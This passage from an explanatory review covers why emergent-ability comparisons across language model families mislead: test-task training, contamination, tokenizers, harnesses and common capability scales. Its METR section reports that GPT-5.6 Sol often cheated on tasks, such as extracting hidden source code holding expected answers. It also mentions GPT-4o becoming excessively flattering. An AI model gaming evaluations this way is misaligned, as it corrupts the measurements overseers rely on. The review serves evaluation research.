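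The researchers also reproduced the gap by finetuning copies of the older models on task data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' actual lead. Finetuning both the copies and the originals then reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each test.

### How the onset moves

Using only the older models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then looked at where MMLU scores begin to rise above chance as finetuning proceeds.

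| Finetuning examples | Compute at which scores begin to rise (operations) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

The onset falls by a factor of about 23, roughly from the compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia to that of the 410-million-parameter one. A straight-line fit of accuracy against the logarithm of compute accounts for 63% of the variation between models before finetuning and 95% after 64,000 examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that emergence gradually disappears, but their own formula still places an onset at 5.6 × 10²⁰, so it is more exact to say that emergence moves to much smaller models. Snell and colleagues found the same kind of shift when they finetuned small models to forecast larger ones.

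Changing the metric doesn't have this effect. The sharp rise on MMLU remained under the Brier score, the smoother measure that removed jumps in Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis.

Equal finetuning also changes the comparison between families, since Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 then follow much the same curve on MMLU. As released, every Pythia model scores near chance, and Qwen 1.5 beats both Pythia and Llama 2 at any given amount of compute. From those scores, a researcher would reasonably report that the ability emerges in Qwen but never in Pythia. Qwen 1.5 had instruction data in its pretraining mixture, whereas Pythia's text probably contained very little.

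The adjustment works less well on harder tests. On MMLU Pro, a version of MMLU with ten options per question, it removed only 19% of the newer models' lead, and only 33% on the hardest problems in MATH. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the finetuning data was too unlike these tests, since most of its questions had four options. Cutting MMLU Pro to four options reduced the remaining lead from 2.4 to 1.6 points, and it was no longer significant. That supports their explanation, but the newer models may also be somewhat better.

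### Does the adjustment change what is being measured?

One objection to finetuning is that it produces a different model. The released Pythia can't answer MMLU questions, even if a finetuned version can, and training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the format of the test.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues answer that people rarely use base models without adapting them, so scores before adaptation are a poor guide to what users will get. They compare the adjustment to how athletes responded to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

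In the follow-up study *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) distinguish a model's readiness, which direct testing measures, from its potential, which testing after equal finetuning measures. They finetuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and checked how far the benchmarks agreed about which models were better. Finetuning raised the average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, from 0.52 to 0.76. This means that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time instead of 76%.

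Better agreement is encouraging, but finetuning would also produce it if it erased real specialisms. The choice of benchmarks may also have increased agreement, because Zhang and colleagues dropped six on which finetuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. How well a base model predicted ordinary text before finetuning was a good guide to its scores afterwards, which is their best evidence that potential is real.

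A fair comparison also requires finetuning to have an equal effect on each model, which using the same data and settings doesn't guarantee. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found that the most important settings differed between model families, and concluded that using one family's recipe on another would distort the comparison. In one check for this problem, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave only the newer models the best of five learning rates, and the gap on MMLU moved from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones.

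The choice of finetuning data can matter more. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) finetuned one small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its MATH500 accuracy varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose reinforcement learning on a single labelled example, then on the test questions without their answers, using the model's most common answer as the target. The choice of labelled example changed the score by less than a point.

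This method nearly eliminated a 27-point average gap between a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and versions that other groups had tuned for reasoning. However, the original gap came from scores in the developers' own papers, so differences in test conditions may account for some of it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics questions also resembles the training that several of the tuned versions had already received, so it may improve the base model as well as familiarise it with the task.

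Researchers making a claim about emergence should show both the unadjusted and adjusted curves. The unadjusted onset describes the models people can download, and the adjusted onset helps show whether a difference between families comes from preparation. The compute required for the adjustment is an obstacle. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 H100 hours for the finetuning and only 400 for the tests. Outsiders usually can't apply the same finetuning to closed models.

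### Contamination

Contamination means that test items are in the training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much this can add to a score by tuning copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. One copy, trained on 15,000 clean examples, averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Another, trained on 13,735 examples that included all six benchmarks three times, averaged 53.3%. Its score on the 2025 AIME problems nearly doubled, from 21.7% to 40.0%, while its score on another mathematics competition didn't change.

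Base models can be contaminated too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some public base models reproduce complete benchmark questions and their reference answers when neither is in the prompt. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. This correction is severe because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised.

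*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reaches a less worrying conclusion after comparing 47 public models' answers to original and paraphrased questions. The models mostly lost similar amounts on the paraphrases, so their rankings rarely changed. For example, suppose model A scores 80% on the originals and model B scores 75%. If both lose 8 points on the paraphrases, A still leads, but if A loses 10 points and B loses 1, B leads by 74% to 70%.

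The two findings may both be right, since one describes a broad set of models and the other focuses on contaminated ones. But contamination can mislead a study of emergence even if it doesn't change how the models rank. If every score rises by 10 points, a smaller model reaches the fixed pass mark that defines onset. Larger models also tend to memorise more of their training data, so the same leaked text can raise their scores more and create a jump in scores as model size increases.

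The available remedies are incomplete. Comparing scores on original and paraphrased questions can underestimate contamination, because a model that has memorised an answer may still produce it when the question is reworded. Developers' own cleaning also has gaps. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on an open set of models, describes removing training documents that share long runs of text with test items, and acknowledges that this misses paraphrases and translations. The cleaning covered only the 18 benchmarks on which the developer reports results, so a researcher who uses a different public test can't rely on it.

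### Parameter counts and distilled models

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. A researcher could plot it next to a dense model of either size.

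The choice between total and active parameters can create or remove a jump in scores. For example, dense models with 4 and 8 billion parameters might score 20 and 30%, while a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, might score 45%. Scores rise steadily when plotted against total parameters, but when they are plotted against active parameters, the smallest model scores highest and the family seems to show inverse scaling.

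Training compute is a better common measure. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per training token, but for a mixture-of-experts model it should include only the active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. Using total parameters would give ten times as much, enough to move an onset far along the compute axis.

Distillation causes a different problem, because it makes the sizes in a family depend on one another. Google trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models to imitate a larger model's predictions, but trained the 27-billion-parameter one on text in the ordinary way. The smaller models may do things they would not have learned from the same text alone. This makes an ability seem to emerge at a smaller size, and it can flatten the curve between 9 and 27 billion parameters, where the training method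 changes. Mistakes can also pass from teacher to student, so the same wrong answer at three sizes may have a single origin.

Developers also train on the outputs of other developers' models. For example, the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead over their base models even after Wang and Heckel applied the adjustment that removed most other gaps. Training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions therefore seems to have given them more than familiarity with the test.

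A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 doesn't clearly belong to either the Qwen or the DeepSeek family. Finding the same ability in R1 and in the distilled Qwen is much weaker confirmation than finding it in models from two laboratories that worked separately. Developers don't always disclose whose outputs they used, so apparently separate families may share a teacher model without outsiders knowing.

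### Tokenizers and chat templates

A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and each family usually has its own. This affects any score that counts tokens. Suppose the right answer to a sum is 4243 and the model writes 4244. If the tokenizer makes each digit a token, three of the four tokens are right. If it cuts the number into pairs of digits, one of the two tokens is right. If the whole number is one token, the model gets no credit. Two families that improve at addition in the same way could therefore have different curves under the same partial-credit rule, one smooth and the other with a jump.

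Loss per token has the same weakness, which matters when researchers use it as the measure of scale. A family with a loss of 2.0 nats per token and four characters per token has a loss of 0.50 nats per character. Another with 2.2 nats per token and five characters per token has a loss of 0.44 nats per character, so it predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token.

Chat templates, the conversation markers that chat models expect, also differ between families, and the test software has to insert the right ones. If it leaves them out or uses another family's, a tuned model may continue the question instead of answering it. This may affect small models more than large ones, in which case the formatting error would make an ability appear to emerge with size.

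### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the sizes of most of their commercial models, so researchers compare product tiers. Huang and colleagues treated the step from GPT-5.4 nano to GPT-5.4 mini as one transition, and the step from 4 to 9 billion parameters in Qwen3.5 as another. On the behaviour that appeared most consistently in their tests, Cliff's delta was 0.37 for the GPT step and 0.72 for the Qwen step. The Qwen model slightly more than doubles in size, but nobody outside OpenAI knows the size ratio between nano and mini. The smaller delta for GPT could reflect a more gradual change in behaviour or a smaller increase in model size.

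Huang and colleagues also recorded in advance where they expected another behaviour, restraint in giving advice, to emerge. The prediction failed in all four closed families they tested. Because the models' sizes are hidden, it is hard to tell whether they were wrong about the behaviour or about how the tiers correspond across families.

The name of a closed model doesn't fully identify it either. The company may add a hidden system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) or replace the model while keeping its name. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that it had become excessively flattering, and withdrew the update within days. A researcher who tested one family before such a change and another family after it could mistake the effect of the update for a difference between families. Testing dated versions, which companies often offer through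 an API (the interface for programmers), avoids part of this problem.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same day

A harness is the software that passes a test to a model and returns the model's actions. Its effect on scores is especially clear on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

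The Standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features built by the model's developer, which for Astra preserve hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but they still differ when the setting is the same.

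| Reasoning setting | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Astra plays these games almost perfectly at every setting with the other harness. Someone who had only the Standard results from "low" upwards might instead conclude that skill at them emerges with more reasoning.

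OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Keeping the model's reasoning and compressing its history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. OpenAI has an interest in showing that the original score underestimated its model's ability, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the explanation.

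The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, while OpenAI set its own limit at 175,000 tokens. For Sol the two limits are nearly the same, because its tokenizer encodes almost every symbol in the game grids as a separate token. With a tokenizer that packed four symbols into each token, the history would reach the character limit at about 44,000 tokens, so the same character limit can restrict some models to a much smaller share of their capacity.

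Mixing harnesses can greatly exaggerate progress. According to *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol but leaves more than a third of the test unsolved.

A shared harness puts a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to rely on retained reasoning, while a custom harness measures the developer's software along with the model. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores with labels. The Standard score is the better starting point for comparing models from different laboratories, but when the two scores differ greatly, a low score may not mean that the model lacks the ability.

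### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Its measured time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

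| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | Over 270 | Beyond the reliable range |

A model that solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails three has a success rate of 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the four tasks are left out. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so whether these tasks lie below or beyond it depends only on how cheating is counted. For Sol, leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

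METR usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this rule puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting Sol's cheating as success would suggest a huge leap in capability, but a fair comparison would require rescoring the Claude models the same way. The usual rule can also understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

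METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It believed, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two labs' models could differ on this test because one set of instructions discouraged cheating more clearly.

### Checks before comparing families

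Researchers can run many of the following checks without training a model, though several depend on what the developer discloses.

| Difference between models | False signature it can produce | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| Test-task training | An ability appears at a small size in one family and never in another | Finetune every model on the same task data, or repeat the test in another answer format |
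| Contamination | An early onset, or a jump in the models that memorise most | Compare original, paraphrased and newly written questions |
| Dense and mixture-of-experts designs | A jump or dip where the design changes | Plot scores against total parameters, active parameters and compute |
| Distillation within a family | An early onset, or a bend where distilled sizes end | Mark the distilled sizes and fit the curve without them |
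| Training on another developer's outputs | Two families seem to confirm each other's onset | Look for disclosed teachers and shared unusual mistakes, and count related families once |
| Tokenizers | A smooth curve in one family and a jump in another | Score characters or numerical error, and use loss per character or byte |
| Chat templates | Small tuned models fail and large ones pass | Use each developer's published template, then repeat with a second format |
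| Undisclosed sizes | A step between product tiers looks like a known step in scale | Report only the order of the tiers, with no slope or onset size |
| Hidden system prompts and silent updates | A behaviour appears or vanishes between test dates | Use dated API versions and repeat a few fixed probes throughout the study |
| Test software | A jump between models tested on different harnesses | Run every model on one shared harness, and report developers' own harnesses separately |
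| Treatment of cheating | A leap or a plateau that depends on the scoring rule | Publish the score under each rule, with the cheating rate |

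## Can model families be placed on a common scale?

To compare model families, a researcher has to choose what to plot their scores against. If an ability appears at 7 billion parameters in one family and at 13 billion in another, the difference means little unless a parameter contributes about as much to performance in both.

### Parameters, compute and pretraining loss

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) lists benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families. The models include phi-1.5, which Microsoft trained on synthetic text, and BLOOM, an open multilingual model.

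| | phi-1.5 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.3 billion | 176 billion |
| Training compute (operations) | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (%) | 44 | 31 |
| HumanEval, writing code (%) | 34 | 12 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 64 | 76 |
| XWinograd, multilingual pronoun puzzles (%) | 51 | 74 |

BLOOM took about 330 times as much compute to train as phi-1.5, yet it does worse on MMLU and at writing code. The figure for phi-1.5 leaves out the compute used to generate its training text, which may explain part of the difference. But BLOOM does better on HellaSwag and XWinograd, so no single correction to phi-1.5's size or compute would make the two models comparable on every test.

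Pretraining loss is more promising, because it measures what training achieved instead of what went into it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss tracks ability across changes in size, architecture and even tokenizer, provided the pretraining data stays the same. Checkpoints from one family can meet that condition, and Snell and colleagues used loss this way in their forecasts. Families from different laboratories almost never meet it, because they are trained on different text.

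To compare families with different training data, researchers have to measure loss on some shared text, and the choice of text affects the result. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they plotted HellaSwag scores against loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve. When they plotted the same scores against loss on text in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better for a given loss. Presumably the C4 models had seen little code and predicted it badly, which raised their loss for a reason unrelated to HellaSwag. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training collection looked better.

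### Pooled trends and family trends

A single trend line fitted to all families can slope in the wrong direction. Suppose family A scores 30, 29 and 28% at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and family B scores 60, 59 and 58% at 10, 30 and 70 billion. With size on a logarithmic axis, the best-fit line through all six results rises by about 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, even though scores within each family fall by about 2.

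Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Family B's models are larger, but they may also have had better training data, and fitting one line to both families attributes the whole difference to size. The difference even looks like a jump between 8 and 10 billion parameters. This mistake is easy to make with real families, because newer ones often include larger models and also have better data and more training on test tasks. The same problem affects a contested power law for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

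The remedy is to give each family f its own intercept and slope:

score = a_f + b_f · log(size) + error

The intercept a_f accounts for a constant advantage, such as better data, and the slope b_f measures how scores change with size within the family. In the example, both slopes are about −2 points per tenfold increase in size.

Three sizes are too few to estimate a slope well. If a family scores 30, 38 and 40% at 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, the fitted slope is 5 points per tenfold increase in size. Its 95% interval runs from about −17 to 27, because fitting a line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter. Seven sizes over the same range, with the same scatter, would narrow the interval to between about 1.4 and 8.6. When Ruan and colleagues extrapolated from single families, they typically needed at least five models. Even then, extrapolating from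 Qwen1.5 or Meta's OPT gave an accurate forecast on one of two tasks and a poor one on the other.

Researchers can get more precise estimates by assuming that all families share one slope and differ only in their intercepts, but this assumption is sometimes clearly false. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Pythia falls from 47.5% at 70 million parameters to 33.0% at 12 billion, while Qwen1.5 rises from 38.3% at 0.5 billion to 59.6% at 72 billion. A hierarchical model is a compromise that moves each family's slope towards the average of all families, and moves it further when the family has few sizes. The slope for a family with only three sizes then depends heavily on other families, which is a problem when testing whether that family differs from them.

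### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues propose a different axis, a latent ability estimated from many tests. They assume that all model families share a few underlying abilities and differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into them.

They start with eight benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics, code, truthfulness and languages other than English. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, then further combinations uncorrelated with it. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together account for about 97%. A model's values on these three components make up its ability S.

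Within a family f, ability rises with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ_f · log C + ν_f

Here θ_f is the family's slope and ν_f is its starting level. If two families both gain one unit of ability per tenfold increase in compute, and one family's line is a unit higher, that family needs a tenth of the compute the other needs to reach any given ability. If their slopes differ, this ratio changes with scale, so no single number describes their relative efficiency.

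A final equation links ability to accuracy on a new task:

log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = β · S + α

The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. Converting it back to accuracy gives a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The weights β and the constant α are the same for every family, so models with the same ability should have the same accuracy even if they come from different families.

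Ruan and colleagues make the scale readable by converting each model's position into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match that model on the task.

### What it forecast about tasks once called emergent

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curves to models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the scores of stronger models. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute, because too many models under the original limit already had nearly perfect scores.

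The predictions closely matched the stronger models' scores and were much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The forecasts for the four tasks held up well. The method did less well on another task from the list, converting text to and from a phonetic alphabet, possibly because none of the eight benchmarks covers that skill.

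They describe the resulting curves as smooth, but a smooth curve can still be steep. Their published formulas imply the following, with compute in Llama 2 equivalents:

| Task | Compute at which accuracy reaches 50% (operations) | Increase in compute that takes accuracy from 10 to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 4.2 × 10²² | 6-fold |
| Two-digit multiplication | 1.0 × 10²³ | 95-fold |
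| Unscrambling words | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 160-fold |
| Persian questions | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 80-fold |

If each model in a family used ten times as much compute as the one before, performance on subtraction could rise entirely between two models and appear to jump from failure to success. Performance on the other three tasks would improve over several models. The results therefore undermine the claim that these abilities are unpredictable much more than the claim that some of them appear suddenly.

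The method can predict a new model's subtraction performance only from its scores on the other benchmarks, so the model must already be trained. Predicting the ability of an untrained model requires θ_f and ν_f for its family, which again raises the problem of having too few model sizes.

The weights are also hard to interpret. In the subtraction formula, XWinograd, the multilingual pronoun test, has the largest weight. One extra percentage point on it multiplies the predicted odds of a correct subtraction by about 1.4. Learning to resolve pronouns is unlikely to teach a model to subtract, so XWinograd scores probably stand in for something else that differs between these models. The formula could fail for a family in which XWinograd scores don't correlate with that other factor.

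### Sloth

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, set out to forecast a large model from the smallest member of its family. One model can't determine both an intercept and a slope, so they borrow the slope from other families. For a model with s parameters and t training tokens, each latent skill follows

skill = α_f + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ log s · log t

Only α_f, the family's efficiency at that skill, varies between families. Parameters and tokens enter separately, so two models with the same total compute can differ in skill. The last term lets the benefit of extra parameters depend on how much text the model was trained on. A sigmoid, or a more flexible rising curve, then converts a weighted sum of the skills into a predicted score for each benchmark, with a floor for guessing.

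Maia Polo and colleagues fitted this to 12 benchmarks and 30 families, including Llama 3, Qwen2 and Yi 1.5. They hid the larger models of one family at a time and predicted their scores. The average error was often lower than that of simpler formulas based on compute. When they fitted three skills, the benchmarks fell into groups that they judged to be reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on parameters and only slightly on tokens, while knowledge depended strongly on both. Instruction tuning greatly improved instruction following but moderately reduced reasoning on average. When they fitted two skills instead of three, instruction following was mixed in with the others.

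Sloth can help a developer decide whether to train a larger model, but it can't show that families scale differently, because it assumes they scale in the same way. Its formula includes an interaction between parameters and training tokens, so it could give opposite slopes on TruthfulQA to Pythia, which trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, and Qwen1.5, which trained on 2.4 to 4 trillion. It could not do so for two families with the same number of tokens. In the data that Ruan and colleagues collected, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the first Llama and the StarCoder models for writing code all trained on about 1 trillion tokens. Llama's TruthfulQA score rises from 34.3% to 39.5% between those sizes, while StarCoder's falls from 45.8% at 1 billion parameters to 40.0% at 15.5 billion. The content of the training text apparently matters as well as the amount.

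### Item response theory

Exam designers have long had to compare people who sat different tests. Item response theory, their usual method, models each question separately. The chance that a test-taker with ability θ answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and the discrimination a sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. With a = 2 and b = 1, test-takers with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 answer correctly 12, 50 and 88% of the time. Multiple-choice tests often need a third constant for guessing. A comment on *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, adds that the theory gives an information curve, which shows how precisely an item measures ability at each level. In this example, the item gives about 40% as much information at an ability of 0 as at 1, and about 1% as much at an ability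 of 4, where nearly everyone answers correctly.

Maia Polo and colleagues used a version of this to predict success over repeated attempts at mathematics problems. They fitted a logistic curve for each question in MATH, using seven models' estimated skills, and accurately predicted pass@k for three larger models they had held out.

The theory also offers a way to find items that favour one family. An item shows differential item functioning if test-takers from two groups have the same ability but different chances of answering it correctly. A common test fits

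log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂F + β₃θF

where F is 1 for models from one family and 0 for models from the other. If β₂ differs from zero, the item favours one family by the same amount, in log-odds, at every ability. If β₃ does, the item separates strong models from weak ones more sharply in one family. The researcher checks whether adding these two terms improves the fit by more than chance would.

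Suppose that, at an estimated ability of zero, Qwen models answer an item correctly 70% of the time and Llama models 50%. Then β₂ is about 0.85. The gap might arise because the item is about Chinese geography or has a format that only Qwen's developers trained on. For emergence, β₃ matters more, because it would reveal a probe on which accuracy rises steeply in one family and slowly in the other, even at equal ability.

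Exam boards run this test on thousands of candidates, but a model family has perhaps three to eight members. Sampling more answers from each model measures it more precisely but doesn't increase the number of models. There are too few models to test single items, so testing whole groups of items, such as all those with lettered options, is more realistic. The earlier finding that newer models lose nearly all their lead on MMLU when the letters are removed is an example of a difference at the group level.

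### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The largest current attempt at a common scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It uses the logistic formula above, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, so two models can be compared even if they share none. The public index uses the same method with a different numerical scale, and Epoch AI now builds it from 41 benchmarks.

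Ho and colleagues used the scale to measure how quickly capability grows with compute in three generations of Llama. Converted to gains per tenfold increase in compute, their estimates are 0.41 units for the first Llama, 0.46 for Llama 2 and 0.28 for Llama 3.1. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 1.05 units. If these slopes are right, even families from a single developer violate the shared-slope assumption. But each slope comes from only four models, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure because they can't explain it. They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year if they use Llama 2's slope, but twentyfold if they use Llama 3.1's.

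Two models can look close on an index built this way and still differ widely on a single benchmark. In the data published with Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 nano at its high reasoning setting has an index of 138.8 and GPT-5 mini at its medium setting has 142.0, but they score 8% and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

A sudden gain on one benchmark barely changes an average over 41 benchmarks. If every family makes the same jump, the fit can represent it as a steep curve for that benchmark, which would appear in Epoch AI's charts of expected scores. If only one family makes it, the formula can't represent the difference, so it appears as a prediction error. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite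 pattern. The errors for each family therefore matter as much as the index when looking for emergence.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulated data with no acceleration, their detector falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. On real data, it identified a break in early 2024, after which frontier capability grew 1.95 times as fast, just below the twofold threshold they had set. Given so many false alarms, this is only weak evidence of a break.

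Gaps in the data on smaller models also limit research on onsets, because many abilities first appear in those models. According to a reply under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the organisation concentrates on frontier models and has patchier data on smaller ones.

### How often scaling laws fail

These methods succeeded on selected tasks, which may not be typical. Lourie and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study that had trained models of many sizes and tested them on 46 tasks, and grouped the tasks by how scores changed with pretraining loss. Scores improved in the smooth, predictable way that scaling laws assume on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

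The 39% success rate is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that an unfamiliar probe will follow a neat curve, but it does not apply to every scaling law. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They put tasks that follow a sigmoid in the "breakthrough" group, although Ruan and colleagues fit a sigmoid. Lourie and colleagues also predict from loss, while Ruan and colleagues predict from scores on several benchmarks.

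Some failures may come from the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from another project that used some of the same training data. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a yes-or-no question set, showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. So whether a task "scales predictably" depends partly on the models tested and how the questions were asked. A researcher should therefore hold back the strongest models in a family and check the forecast against them before relying on any curve.

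### If benchmarks define the scale

A latent ability estimated from benchmarks rises whenever benchmark scores rise, for whatever reason. Test-task training therefore enters the scale itself.

Suppose model families A and B are equally able. Both score 50 on a scale built from multiple-choice tests and 40% on a new probe. A's developer then adds multiple-choice exercises to its training, which moves A to 60 on the scale. If the new probe is also multiple-choice, A's score on it rises too, perhaps to 50%. Both families then lie on one rising curve, and a difference in preparation looks like a difference in ability. If the probe has another format, A still scores 40% on it but is now at 60 on the scale, so A wrongly appears to acquire the ability it tests later than B.

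The strongest evidence for these scales doesn't rule out that some families score higher because their developers prepared them for the benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues found that their main component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute within each family. If a developer prepares every model size equally, the family's line moves up but stays just as straight, so the preparation looks like more efficient use of compute. The family intercept in Sloth can't separate the two either. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for benchmark contamination. Differential item functioning also can't detect preparation that helps on every item, because that preparation raises the ability estimate itself.

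Better evidence comes from predicting results on tests that aren't part of the scale. Ho and colleagues fitted a relation between capability and METR's time horizons on about 60% of the models that had both measures, then checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Practice with multiple-choice questions alone probably wouldn't produce that result, since METR's tasks involve long pieces of software work. But the strong correlation is less surprising than it seems, because developers also train for software tasks and both measures rise with release date.

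Leaving benchmarks related to the forecast task out of the scale helps. Ruan and colleagues removed GSM8K before forecasting arithmetic, because including it would have made the prediction too easy. For open models, a researcher can also build the scale twice, first from the scores of the models as released and then from their scores after they all receive the same finetuning, as Zhang and colleagues did. If one family's onset moves relative to another's between the two versions, test preparation is a likely cause.

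## Do different families acquire abilities in the same order?

Comparing the order in which abilities appear partly avoids the problem of finding a common scale. If two families both learn plurals before French, they share that order regardless of how many parameters or training tokens each one needed. A family that learns every ability twice as fast as another still learns them in the same order.

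Liu and colleagues used the 91 short tasks mentioned earlier to look for a shared order. Of these, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, naming a country's capital or translating a word. The other 38 are composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards ("olleh").

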